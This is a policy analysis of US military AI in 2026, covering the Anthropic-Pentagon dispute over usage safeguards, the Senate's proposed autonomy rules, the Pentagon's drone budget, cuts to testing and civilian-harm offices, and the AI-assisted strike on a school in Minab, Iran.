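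Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with what Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls "unprecedented coercive actions". It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence contracts.

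The courts have ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

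The government has a serious argument that voters can remove a president but not a company's board, and that a commander cannot plan around software its maker might switch off during an operation. NSPM-11 addresses this concern by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. But the maker may know better than the government where its model fails, and a contract limit is one of the few checks that officials in a hurry cannot waive by themselves.

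Even a successful refusal would be a weak check, because it would cover only one company's products and NSPM-11 directs agencies to buy from several suppliers. The memorandum also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. A supplier can still decline to sell, but the Anthropic case has made refusing riskier, so other companies may raise their doubts privately or keep quiet.

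### The Senate's proposed rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act on 10 June, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. According to Liang, the draft would write the directive's review process into law. The Barrier Removal Board could then no longer waive the process, because it can waive only non-statutory requirements. The legal change therefore matters even where the wording repeats existing policy.

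The draft also makes "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific, a phrase the directive has never clearly defined. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. DOT&E would check that weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Without more testers, this requirement could lead to long delays or superficial reviews.

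A new database would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Officials would then have figures for what went wrong as well as for how quickly they deployed, which would partly correct the imbalance in Hegseth's speed reports. Near misses are particularly informative when accidents are rare. The Air Force, for example, learned a great deal about its bombs from one that did not explode at Goldsboro.

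The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI and proposed a command for robotics and autonomous systems. Hegseth has since proposed his own Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate draft would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. It would also require the Pentagon to study whether relying on AI erodes essential military skills.

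Republicans on the committee accepted most of these rules, which largely came from a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The House committee's version would instead require the Pentagon to update its directive, taking many of the same issues into account. In the summer of 2026 the Senate rules were still a committee proposal, and Liang said it was uncertain whether they would pass the full Congress.

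### The case for speed

The best argument for Hegseth's rules is that delay can make soldiers less safe. Suppose a new model appears every four months and each makes a third fewer mistakes than the one before. If approval takes a year, soldiers are using a model three versions old that makes about 3.4 times as many mistakes as the newest one. A long review may then cause more errors than it prevents.

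Fielding a system early also exposes problems that testers did not imagine. Hegseth wants operators to send feedback "within days not years" so that developers can fix faults quickly. Many of the obstacles he wants to remove do little for safety. If one office has already checked that a program is secure, a second office gains little by repeating the check. Hiring an engineer in two months instead of ten might let the Pentagon test more.

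The argument is stronger if a rival will deploy its systems even when America holds back. Trump claims in NSPM-11 that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. If that is right, American restraint may protect nobody, and troops who first meet an enemy's AI in battle will have had no chance to learn how to fight it. OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge* accuses critics of overlooking the need to stay ahead of rivals.

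These points justify removing much of the paperwork, but not treating every use of AI alike. The same memo covers office assistants and systems that help choose targets. Misidentifying a target can kill a family or start a crisis, which is far more serious than an afternoon wasted on a wrong answer about travel expenses. The calculation about old models also concerns average errors, and a model that is better on average can still be worse at the one task a commander depends on.

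Learning in the field works best when mistakes are frequent, visible and do little harm. Soldiers quickly notice if a drone keeps losing its signal, but they may never find out that a decision-support system has been slightly too confident about thousands of targets. A faulty warning of a nuclear attack might leave no time to fix the system that produced it.

Careful testing can also speed up adoption by giving users a reason to trust a system. GAO notes that the Pentagon originally justified Responsible AI for this reason. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that Responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". If Daniels is right, cutting tests also reduces military performance.

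The emergency also has no obvious end. Wartime governments accept extra accidents because they expect the war to finish, but Hegseth expects the AI race to last for "the foreseeable future", so exceptions made for it could easily become the normal rule.

### How far rivalry explains the rules

The January memo is much better evidence of a race's influence than the order that cut DOT&E. In the memo, which is itself a signed order, Hegseth gave competition as his reason for particular rules. He wrote that military AI is a race "and therefore speed wins", and then introduced the speed metrics in the same paragraph.

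However, he named no rival country, and he described the race as "fueled by" innovation in America's private sector. Michael made a similar point when the strategy came out, promising in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* that the department would "match the velocity of America's AI industry". Some of the pressure would therefore exist even if China's armed forces stopped buying AI, because American companies would keep releasing new models and the Pentagon would not want to use old ones.

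Domestic politics explains other parts of the change. A new administration was undoing its predecessor's policies, and the rule against "ideological tuning" is part of a campaign against diversity programmes that has little to do with military rivalry. Hegseth had already shown his dislike of bureaucracy in the cuts of 2025. AI companies also stand to gain from a customer that buys new models every few months, though the memo contains no evidence that they influenced it. The 30-day rule and the waiver board follow more directly from the belief in a race.

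The strategy's clearest effect is on authority, and how much safety work it has displaced is less certain. One board can now waive requirements that used to bind a programme, and officials who want more time have to argue against a stated presumption in favour of speed. The president also cancelled NSM-25's checks before their replacements existed. The shortage of Responsible AI staff is weaker evidence, because the CDAO's reorganisation at least partly caused it. None of this shows that a particular system reached troops without a test it would otherwise have had. The evidence that competition has reduced safety officials' authority is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that it has reduced testing is only suggestive. A list of the requirements the Barrier Removal Board has waived, and for which systems, would be far better evidence than another strategy document.

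## The 2027 budget request for autonomous warfare

Hegseth's AI strategy made it easier to field systems quickly, and the budget he requested for 2027 would pay for far more of them. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which tests and develops drones, up from $225.9 million for 2026. The increase appears to be the largest in one year for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Nearly all of the money depends on a bill that Congress has not passed and probably will not.

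### From Replicator to a new command

DAWG grew out of Replicator, a programme that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced in August 2023. Hicks wanted to field thousands of "attritable" drones (cheap enough to lose) within two years. She presented them as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Unlike the order that cut DOT&E, Replicator was justified from the start as a response to a named rival.

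The programme struggled to meet its targets. DroneXL (2026), a news site about drones, reports that the *Wall Street Journal* revealed a series of test failures in September 2025 and that the Pentagon moved the programme to Special Operations Command late that year. The failures are partly good news, since testers found the faults before an enemy did. They would be more worrying if the Pentagon bought the same drones in bulk without fixing them, but budget figures can't show whether it plans to.

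In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, described DAWG as a "pathfinder" whose staff work alongside companies, testing drones and the software that coordinates them and giving immediate feedback. This testing can catch faults early, but it is not independent, because the people judging the drones belong to the office that wants to field them.

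The Pentagon has since reorganised its drone work twice. In July 2026 it put DAWG under a new manager for unmanned systems. The manager also took over all autonomous ground vehicles, nearly all uncrewed surface vessels and the software for drone swarms, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to bring the services' scattered drone efforts together. The planning team, Project Agincourt, aims to have the command operating by 1 October 2027.

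A memo of 30 November gave the team its first deadlines, according to Vincent. The team had to direct the services on careers in robotics by 4 December, and it must discuss weapons-buying powers with Congress by the end of the month and nominate a commander by 7 January. None of the deadlines Vincent lists concerns testing or safety, though a one-page memo leaves out a great deal. The command needs legislation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reported that in June a Senate committee proposed letting the Pentagon create one. If Congress does not act, the memo would have Hegseth delegate the powers he already has.

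### What the request contains

Only $1 billion of DAWG's $54.6 billion is in the Pentagon's regular budget. The Pentagon put the other $53.6 billion in a planned reconciliation bill, which Republicans could pass in the Senate by a simple majority, without Democratic votes. The defence request as a whole relies less on reconciliation, with $1.15 trillion in the regular budget and $350 billion in reconciliation, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The new command's start-up money is also supposed to come from reconciliation, as Myers reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (2026).

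Hurst gave three reasons for the split. The Pentagon has more time to spend reconciliation money, it wanted a one-time increase for some programmes, and the technology is changing quickly. The extra time could help testing, because an office with several years to spend its money has less reason to sign a contract before the trial results arrive.

The increase from $225.9 million is mostly new money, but it overstates how much American drone spending would grow. In 2026 DAWG was a small office that mainly tested equipment. The services bought drones from their own budgets, and DAWG's figure excludes those purchases. The programmes transferred in July cannot explain the increase, because the Pentagon had made its request three months earlier. But if the Pentagon publishes a single figure next year for the new manager's whole portfolio, some of the apparent growth will come from including those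 existing programmes.

DAWG's share also leaves out about $20 billion of the $75 billion that the Pentagon wants for drones and defences against them.

All of DAWG's money is for research and development. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, explained that DAWG would buy smaller lots of whatever worked rather than settle on one design and buy it for years. This suits a technology that changes every few months, but it could also weaken operational testing. The rule that often limits purchases to about 10 per cent until DOT&E has reported makes most sense for a weapon with a settled design and a planned production run. A drone that keeps changing and never enters full production might not reach the point where a report is due.

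### What Congress has approved

By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither a full-year defence budget for 2027 nor the reconciliation bill. House appropriators released a $1 trillion defence bill in June (Insinna, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*, 2026). In July Senate Democrats blocked the annual defence bill in protest at the war with Iran (ABC News, *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war*, 2026).

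The reconciliation request has fared worse. A House plan in July contained only $73 billion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push* (Sivak and Touchberry, 2026) describes that as far too little for Republican defence hawks. In October Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion for autonomous systems through reconciliation (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Republicans then lost the midterm elections, and Democrats take control of the House in January. House Republicans said in November that the $350 billion package was dead on arrival without spending cuts (Santaliz, 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*). The Senate majority leader, John Thune, still called reconciliation an option.

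The Senate's appropriators would put some of the money in the regular budget instead. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, their bill provides $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for DAWG, spread across the services. With the $1 billion in the regular request, DAWG's programmes would get about $4 billion, which is 7 per cent of what the Pentagon asked for but nearly 18 times what they got in 2026.

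The senators objected more to one-time funding than to drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that firms will not invest in research and factories without steady orders. It also notes that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation act, the Pentagon had committed only half of the act's defence money.

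The government is running on a stopgap law that broadly continues the previous year's spending and expires on 11 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend it to 19 March 2027. Under that extension, DAWG would spend nearly half the budget year at roughly its 2026 rate unless Congress makes an exception for the office, as the House text does for submarines.

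### Whether military AI is an arms race

In 2021, Scharre argued that military AI was not an arms race, partly because spending on it was so low. AI accounted for about $5 billion, or 0.7 per cent, of the Pentagon's budget.

The 2027 request seems to contradict this argument only if drones count as AI. According to DefenseScoop, budget documents list $58.5 billion for AI and a project to connect the services' sensors and commanders, including about $54 billion for autonomous systems. The table shows AI's share under different ways of counting.

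| What is counted | Amount | Share of the Pentagon's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Scharre's figure for AI, published in 2021 | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| 2027 request, with autonomous systems | $58.5 billion | 3.9% |
| 2027 request, without autonomous systems | $4.5 billion | 0.3% |
| Senate committee's bill, with autonomous systems | At most $8.5 billion | At most 0.8% |

The last row adds DAWG's $4 billion to the $4.5 billion for other AI. This total is an upper limit because some of the other AI money may also depend on reconciliation. The drop from 0.7 to 0.3 per cent does not show that spending on AI fell, since different people compiled the two figures and probably differed on what to count as AI spending.

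Neither extreme is a good way to count. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, points out that Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon by the operator's role in targeting, regardless of its components. By that definition, a drone that a soldier steers by video link is not autonomous, however much it costs. Even for an autonomous drone, much of the price goes on motors, airframe and explosives. If software made up a tenth of what DAWG would buy, the Pentagon would spend about $9.9 billion on AI in 2027, or 0.7 per cent of the full request, the same share that Scharre gave.

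Wallace's test uses total military spending, so it avoids this problem. Bloomberg Government calculates that the full American request is 42 per cent larger than the 2026 budget. The law firm Greenberg Traurig puts the increase at about 44 per cent and calls it the largest since the Korean War. Both figures are far above Wallace's threshold of 10 per cent a year after inflation. However, Breaking Defense suggested that 2027 might be a one-year surge, and Wallace smoothed spending over several years so that a single jump would count for less.

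Without reconciliation the growth is much smaller. The Senate committee's bill comes to about $1,073 billion. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $848 billion in its regular budget and $113 billion through reconciliation, according to the *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview*. The bill is about 12 per cent larger than that combined request, before inflation. The totals don't cover quite the same accounts, so real growth could be above or below 10 per cent.

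China's official defence budget has grown by about 7 per cent a year since 2022. This is above the 4 to 5 per cent that Wallace considered normal but below the threshold for an arms race. Outside estimates of the total are higher than the official figure, but a larger total does not by itself mean faster growth. Wallace's definition requires both rivals to grow abnormally fast, so the competition between the United States and China does not meet it even if Congress approves the full request. Nobody can run the same test on AI spending alone, because China does not publish a figure for it.

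Scharre has more recently described the contest as one of adoption, in which both armed forces can get similar technology and the one that uses it better gains the advantage. This fits the American documents well. The Department of War's January memo tells the armed forces to build on their lead over adversaries "in integrating this technology", which is a different aim from having more of it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, notes that Trump's AI plan makes American military preeminence depend on adopting AI aggressively, but questions whether the armed forces can transform themselves in the near future.

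The distinction matters for safety. A country can win a contest in numbers by spending more, and it can spend more on testing at the same time. A contest over adoption depends on trained people, time on test ranges and commanders willing to change how their units work, all of which are scarce and also needed for testing.

### Ukraine and other reasons to buy drones

The Pentagon would probably want many more drones even if China were not building up its armed forces. Russia and Ukraine have used them on a vast scale since 2022, and Hegseth wrote in a July 2025 memo that drones had caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine. Buying a weapon because it worked in another country's war is different from buying it because a rival is arming, but the two motives are hard to separate here because Replicator's drones were intended mainly for the Pacific.

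Cost is another reason. If a $1 million missile shoots down a $50,000 drone, the defender pays 20 times as much as the attacker, and an enemy with enough drones can exhaust the defender's supply of missiles. The new command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", and the Senate committee wrote that American operations in 2026 had exposed how limited the country's munitions stocks were.

The war in Ukraine affects testing as well as spending. A drone that finds its target despite Russian jamming has passed a harder trial than most test ranges can offer, so a buyer can reasonably ask for less proof. But many of these drones fly only a few dozen kilometres, and success over a trench in Donetsk is weak evidence of how a drone would perform on long flights over the sea, and even weaker evidence of whether a swarm would misread a Chinese patrol in peacetime.

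Domestic politics probably explains some of the total. The Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* quotes Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, complaining that Trump "thought of the highest number he could fathom and then tweeted it". Coons is an opponent, but the request's regular budget would have grown a great deal even without the drones. Rivalry is probably also a cause. The Pentagon's document on the 2026 reconciliation money cites China's "unprecedented military buildup" as a reason for it, and the Senate committee lists China first among four adversaries.

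### Whether the growth takes anything from safety work

These figures do not fit the simplest form of crowding out, in which drones take money that testing would have received. Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff almost a year before the Pentagon requested the $54.6 billion. The cut the Pentagon then proposed to the office's 2027 budget equals only about 0.4 per cent of the increase it wanted for DAWG.

Money could become a constraint if reconciliation fails. *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that Emil Michael said in June that the Pentagon would then make other trade-offs, and asked how many "exquisite weapons and systems" it was willing to sacrifice for cheap autonomous ones. He meant expensive traditional weapons, so testing was not his first candidate for cuts. But DAWG and DOT&E both draw on the research and testing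 budget, and DOT&E has no manufacturer to lobby for it. Drones are therefore more likely to take money from testing if Congress refuses the extra funding than if it provides it.

A rising budget does not protect staff and time in the same way. If DAWG received its $53.6 billion from reconciliation and committed it as slowly as the Pentagon did its 2025 money, it would still sign contracts for about $27 billion in the first year, almost 120 times its whole 2026 budget. Congress can approve such a sum quickly, but DAWG would be competing with drone makers to hire the few engineers who know how autonomous systems fail. The Department of Defense's July memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, gave the new manager control of DAWG's missions and funding but left its staff and posts where they were.

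Some of the specialists may not exist. In June Gallego asked Hegseth whether DAWG had anyone dedicated to analysing the risk to civilians while it develops, tests and fields weapons. An office with a few hundred million dollars might reasonably borrow such people from elsewhere, but one with tens of billions would need its own. It would need them before choosing its designs, because a limit on where a drone may search for targets is much easier to build in than to add later.

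The services also have to work out how to use the drones. They have no established doctrine for swarm warfare, meaning no agreed methods that units can train on (Defense One, 2026). Doctrine is partly stability planning because it would settle, for instance, whether a swarm may defend itself when a foreign ship comes close, and who can call it back if the radio link fails. Writing it takes exercises and the attention of senior officers, who over the next year will also be setting up a command, designing career paths and negotiating with Congress. The new command could eventually help by making one officer responsible for questions that no single service now handles.

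Congress has started to treat testing as something the build-up needs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, has a section on DOT&E's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, both of which suffered after the 2025 order. Other sections cover regional test hubs and require test and training corridors for small drones. These measures would ease the shortage of test sites sooner than the shortage of testers, and an authorisation act does not provide the money for sites or testers.

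## AI-assisted targeting and civilian-harm checks in the 2026 Iran war

Most of the drones in the 2027 request do not exist yet, but American forces already use AI on a large scale to find targets. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. One of the buildings hit that day was a primary school in the southern city of Minab.

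A year earlier, the Pentagon had begun dismantling a risk-assessment programme meant to prevent such mistakes.

### From raw intelligence to an approved strike

Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and picks out possible targets, according to Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* says that Anthropic's Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not create targets directly.

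Officers then have to identify what is at each location and work out coordinates for a weapon. In the Iran war, this was the job of Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. Some of its material was old. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials had been developing Iranian targets for several years and added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war.

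People can catch a mistake at several points. Intelligence officers review the software's findings, and planners consult a no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals. Officers can also check whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, a step called "target vetting". The Decoder describes this step as optional, though a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip it. The commander then decides whether to strike, and must distinguish military from civilian objects.

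Several of these checks can rely on the same records, so they are less independent than they look. If a database lists a school as a naval building, an officer who compares the target with the database will find a match. To catch the error, somebody has to look at a recent picture or an ordinary map.

According to O'Connor, 13,000 targets had been struck by the end of the first month. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, cited 13,629 munitions. The three figures count different things, but they all imply several hundred decisions a day.

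### What the civilian-harm programme did

In August 2021 an American missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine relatives, seven of them children. A year later the Pentagon adopted a plan for "civilian harm mitigation and response", building on work begun under the first Trump administration. According to ProPublica, about 200 people worked on it, including roughly 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon.

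Before an operation, the staff were supposed to map where civilians lived and moved, and to check and update the no-strike list. Afterwards they would assess reports of harm, find out what had gone wrong and put the lessons into training. Partly to avoid misidentifying targets, the Army also reopened a school for "red teams", whose members challenge a plan's assumptions. The centre could advise commanders but had no part in deciding to strike and no power of legal review, as one of its former officials, Wes Bryant, told the Daily Herald.

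The programme was unfinished when the cuts began. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives and partly completed the other four. But hiring was slow, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to assign tasks to offices. Testers found a new civilian-harm database unusable. The Joint Staff had also not set a common standard for how certain an officer must be before treating a target as positively identified, a gap that predated the cuts and matters for Minab.

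### The cuts of 2025

Days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, his transition team told Pentagon officials it wanted to review and possibly abolish the centre, The Washington Post reported. An official statement quoted in The Independent's *Trump admin is working to dismantle Pentagon office* (2025) called such reviews "routine in a new administration".

That February the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each sent Hegseth proposals to eliminate or greatly reduce the centre. On 29 May, two days after Hegseth ordered the cuts to DOT&E, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre to exist. Hegseth had still not announced a decision by April 2026, but the steering committee stopped meeting anyway, and the Army stopped paying for the database and the red-team instructors.

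The centre shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). CENTCOM's team went from ten to one. Former staff told ProPublica that the whole programme had lost about 90 per cent of its staff, though they said CENTCOM refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign.

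Officials gave two main reasons for the cuts: "lethality", Hegseth's word for concentrating on fighting power, and saving money. Stars and Stripes (2025) described the cuts as part of a shift away from protecting civilians so that commanders could focus on lethality. *The Pentagon is About to Make a Big Mistake* (Finkelstein, 2025) notes that Hegseth announced an 8 per cent reduction in February, following guidance from the Department of Government Efficiency, and singled out "non-lethal programs". According to *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025), an Army official called the centre's absorption into other offices "streamlining", while a colleague called it "strategic sidelining".

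The programme's critics also argued that the laws of war and normal targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that another layer of oversight could make commanders hesitate when they need to act quickly. Like the argument for shrinking DOT&E, this one depends on the existing safeguards working.

The Pentagon denies that it abandoned the programme. The Department of War (2026) states in its annual report on the centre that it kept the centre running throughout the 2025 budget year, and the policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told the inspector general that the centre's full-time staff satisfied the law. The inspector general disagreed because the law also lists tasks the centre must carry out, and nine people could hardly do them all without the planned database.

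### Review time per target

No public source shows how long anyone spent checking each target, but some simple assumptions give an idea of what the staff cuts meant. Suppose CENTCOM's civilian-harm team has to check 1,000 targets. In the middle column below, each person works one 12-hour shift on the day of the strikes. In the last column, each person has four weeks to prepare, working 50 hours a week.

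| Reviewers | Time per target, on the day | Time per target, with four weeks' preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the old team) | 7 minutes | 2 hours |
| 5 (if CENTCOM refilled four posts) | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 (after the cuts) | 43 seconds | 12 minutes |

If properly checking a file against recent images and maps takes two hours, the old team could have finished in those four weeks, while one person would have needed 40. On the day itself, no team of this size could do much more than glance at each file, so the useful checking has to happen before the war starts.

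The calculation leaves out the intelligence analysts and lawyers who also examine targets, and the civilian-harm team was never meant to check everything alone. A small team can also start with the doubtful cases. If the database marked 100 of the 1,000 entries as out of date, one person could check those 100 in the four weeks. This approach would not help much if most of the entries were out of date.

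AI might do some of the lost staff's work. The centre developed an AI assistant that cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent in an Army exercise, according to The Intercept. At that rate, a two-hour check would take less than four minutes, and one person could check 1,000 targets in 60 hours. The time saved is useful only if the assistant draws on current information, because with the faulty database it would still have produced the wrong answer about Minab.

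### The strike on Minab

The school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images show separate entrances by early 2016 and that a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site seemed to have become a school but recorded this in a software tool that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to press reports cited in a July letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026). Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody corrected the database.

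One reason may be that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the database, had not treated Iran's navy as a high priority. It had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. CENTCOM then used the agency's outdated information to create the strike coordinates, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

Three anonymous sources told CNN that, shortly before the war, senior officers received messages saying that intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Consortium News, *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre*, 2026). Two of the sources said that commanders went ahead for "expediency", because they did not want to hold up the supply of targets. The warnings apparently concerned the age of the intelligence in general, and none of the sources is quoted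 as saying that a commander knew the building was a school.

At least two missiles hit the school and a pharmacy next to it on the morning of 28 February. Airwars (2026), a British group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. O'Connor gives 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

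A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had aimed at the school building, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The conclusion that the school was the target is consistent with reports of outdated intelligence, because a crew can hit the building it was given and still be wrong about what the building is.

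### What AI had to do with it

O'Connor writes that press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The evidence is weakest for over-reliance on AI. The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were at fault. But the known errors are a note in the wrong place, a database that nobody corrected and a decision to proceed, and people could have made all of them without AI.

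According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the warnings were built into the platform that officers use to develop targets. If so, people overrode the software's warnings, and in this respect they relied on it too little rather than too much.

AI may still have contributed by increasing the number of targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each intelligence package, and that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software does so much of the work. An old database with a few hundred errors is much more dangerous if a military can work through all of it in a few days.

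Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic was already in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported that month. Neither statement does much to settle whether the companies' AI was at fault, because Palantir has an interest in the answer and Anthropic could not say whether its model had made a mistake without knowing what the model had been used for.

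The Pentagon could clear up some of this by publishing its own investigation. The investigators gave their findings to CENTCOM in April, and an official quoted by Egypt Independent blamed the delay on the need to look further into failures that went back years. The Pentagon had released nothing by 26 November, although an American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck.

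### Speed, politics or an ordinary error

The strike may have gone wrong because officials removed checks to gain speed, because they removed them for political reasons, or because of the kind of intelligence error that happens in any war. These explanations can all be partly true, since they concern different stages.

The original mistake was an ordinary error that dates from 2019 at the latest, six years before the cuts. It went uncorrected even while the civilian-harm programme was growing, from 2023 to early 2025. American forces have also made terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, and in 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people.

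Politics best explains the cuts to the programme. Even before taking office, the transition team wanted to consider closing the centre, so it was not reacting to delays in its own operations. Hegseth had long objected to restrictive rules of engagement, and he fired the services' top military lawyers in February 2025. Cost-cutting contributed, but a general 8 per cent reduction does not explain why the centre lost three-quarters of its staff. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote in April that Hegseth had reportedly overruled top military leaders to make the cuts, which suggests that the armed forces had not asked for them.

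If CNN's sources are right, the desire for speed best explains the decision to bypass the warnings. Commanders had good reason to hurry on the first day, since leaders can hide and mobile missiles can move once an attack begins. That reason applies poorly to a building that had been in the same place for years, and commanders could have left it until someone had looked at a recent photograph. They also do not seem to have needed the extra targets for long, because by July Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list was mostly exhausted.

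It is much harder to tell whether the old programme would have prevented the strike. Former staff told ProPublica that they would have started mapping civilian sites months earlier and checked the no-strike list. That is plausible, since the school was on public maps. But the former staff have an interest in defending their work, and they could only have advised. A defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre. The investigation could help answer this by showing whether the school was on the no-strike list, how many other targets carried the same warning and who decided to go ahead.

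The case therefore meets the first condition for crowding out, because the programme lost most of its staff and commanders reportedly bypassed a check. It does not meet the second, because the haste came from a war with Iran, which was not competing with the United States in military AI, and officials gave reasons for the cuts that were unrelated to keeping up with China. In his AI strategy, issued seven weeks before the war, Hegseth told officials to treat risk as if the country were already fighting. This instruction may have encouraged commanders to proceed, but no published account connects it to their decision.

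The Pentagon has restored little of the lost work apart from the few posts at CENTCOM. Colby rejected the inspector general's call for a plan to comply with the law. In May, Cooper said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, and knew of only one active investigation into civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever or whatever made the decision. Without those checks, the armed forces cannot know how many other entries in the database were wrong.

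## Long-range assessment and arms-control talks, 2023–2026

The Office of Net Assessment (ONA), a small Pentagon office, was meant to help leaders avoid misjudging their rivals 20 or 30 years ahead. Hegseth closed it on 13 March 2025, eleven weeks before he cut DOT&E. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. Over the same period, governments held more talks about military AI than before but promised very little.

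### The Office of Net Assessment

The Pentagon set up ONA in 1973 to produce net assessments, or long-range comparisons of rival military powers. Andrew Marshall, its first director, stayed until 2015, according to a Department of Defense list of key officials (2026). CNAS's *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025) explains that ONA sent its findings straight to the Pentagon's leaders so that other offices could not block or weaken them. In the 1990s, ONA concluded that China meant to overturn the American-led order, when most people in Washington expected China to fit into it.

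ONA had about a dozen staff and cost $10–20 million a year, according to *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a *New York Times* article reprinted in the *Honolulu Star-Advertiser*. Grassley (2020), the Iowa senator who was its most persistent critic, put its average annual budget at about $17 million for 2007–2019, with a low of about $9 million in 2014. That average is 0.002 per cent of an $850 billion defence budget.

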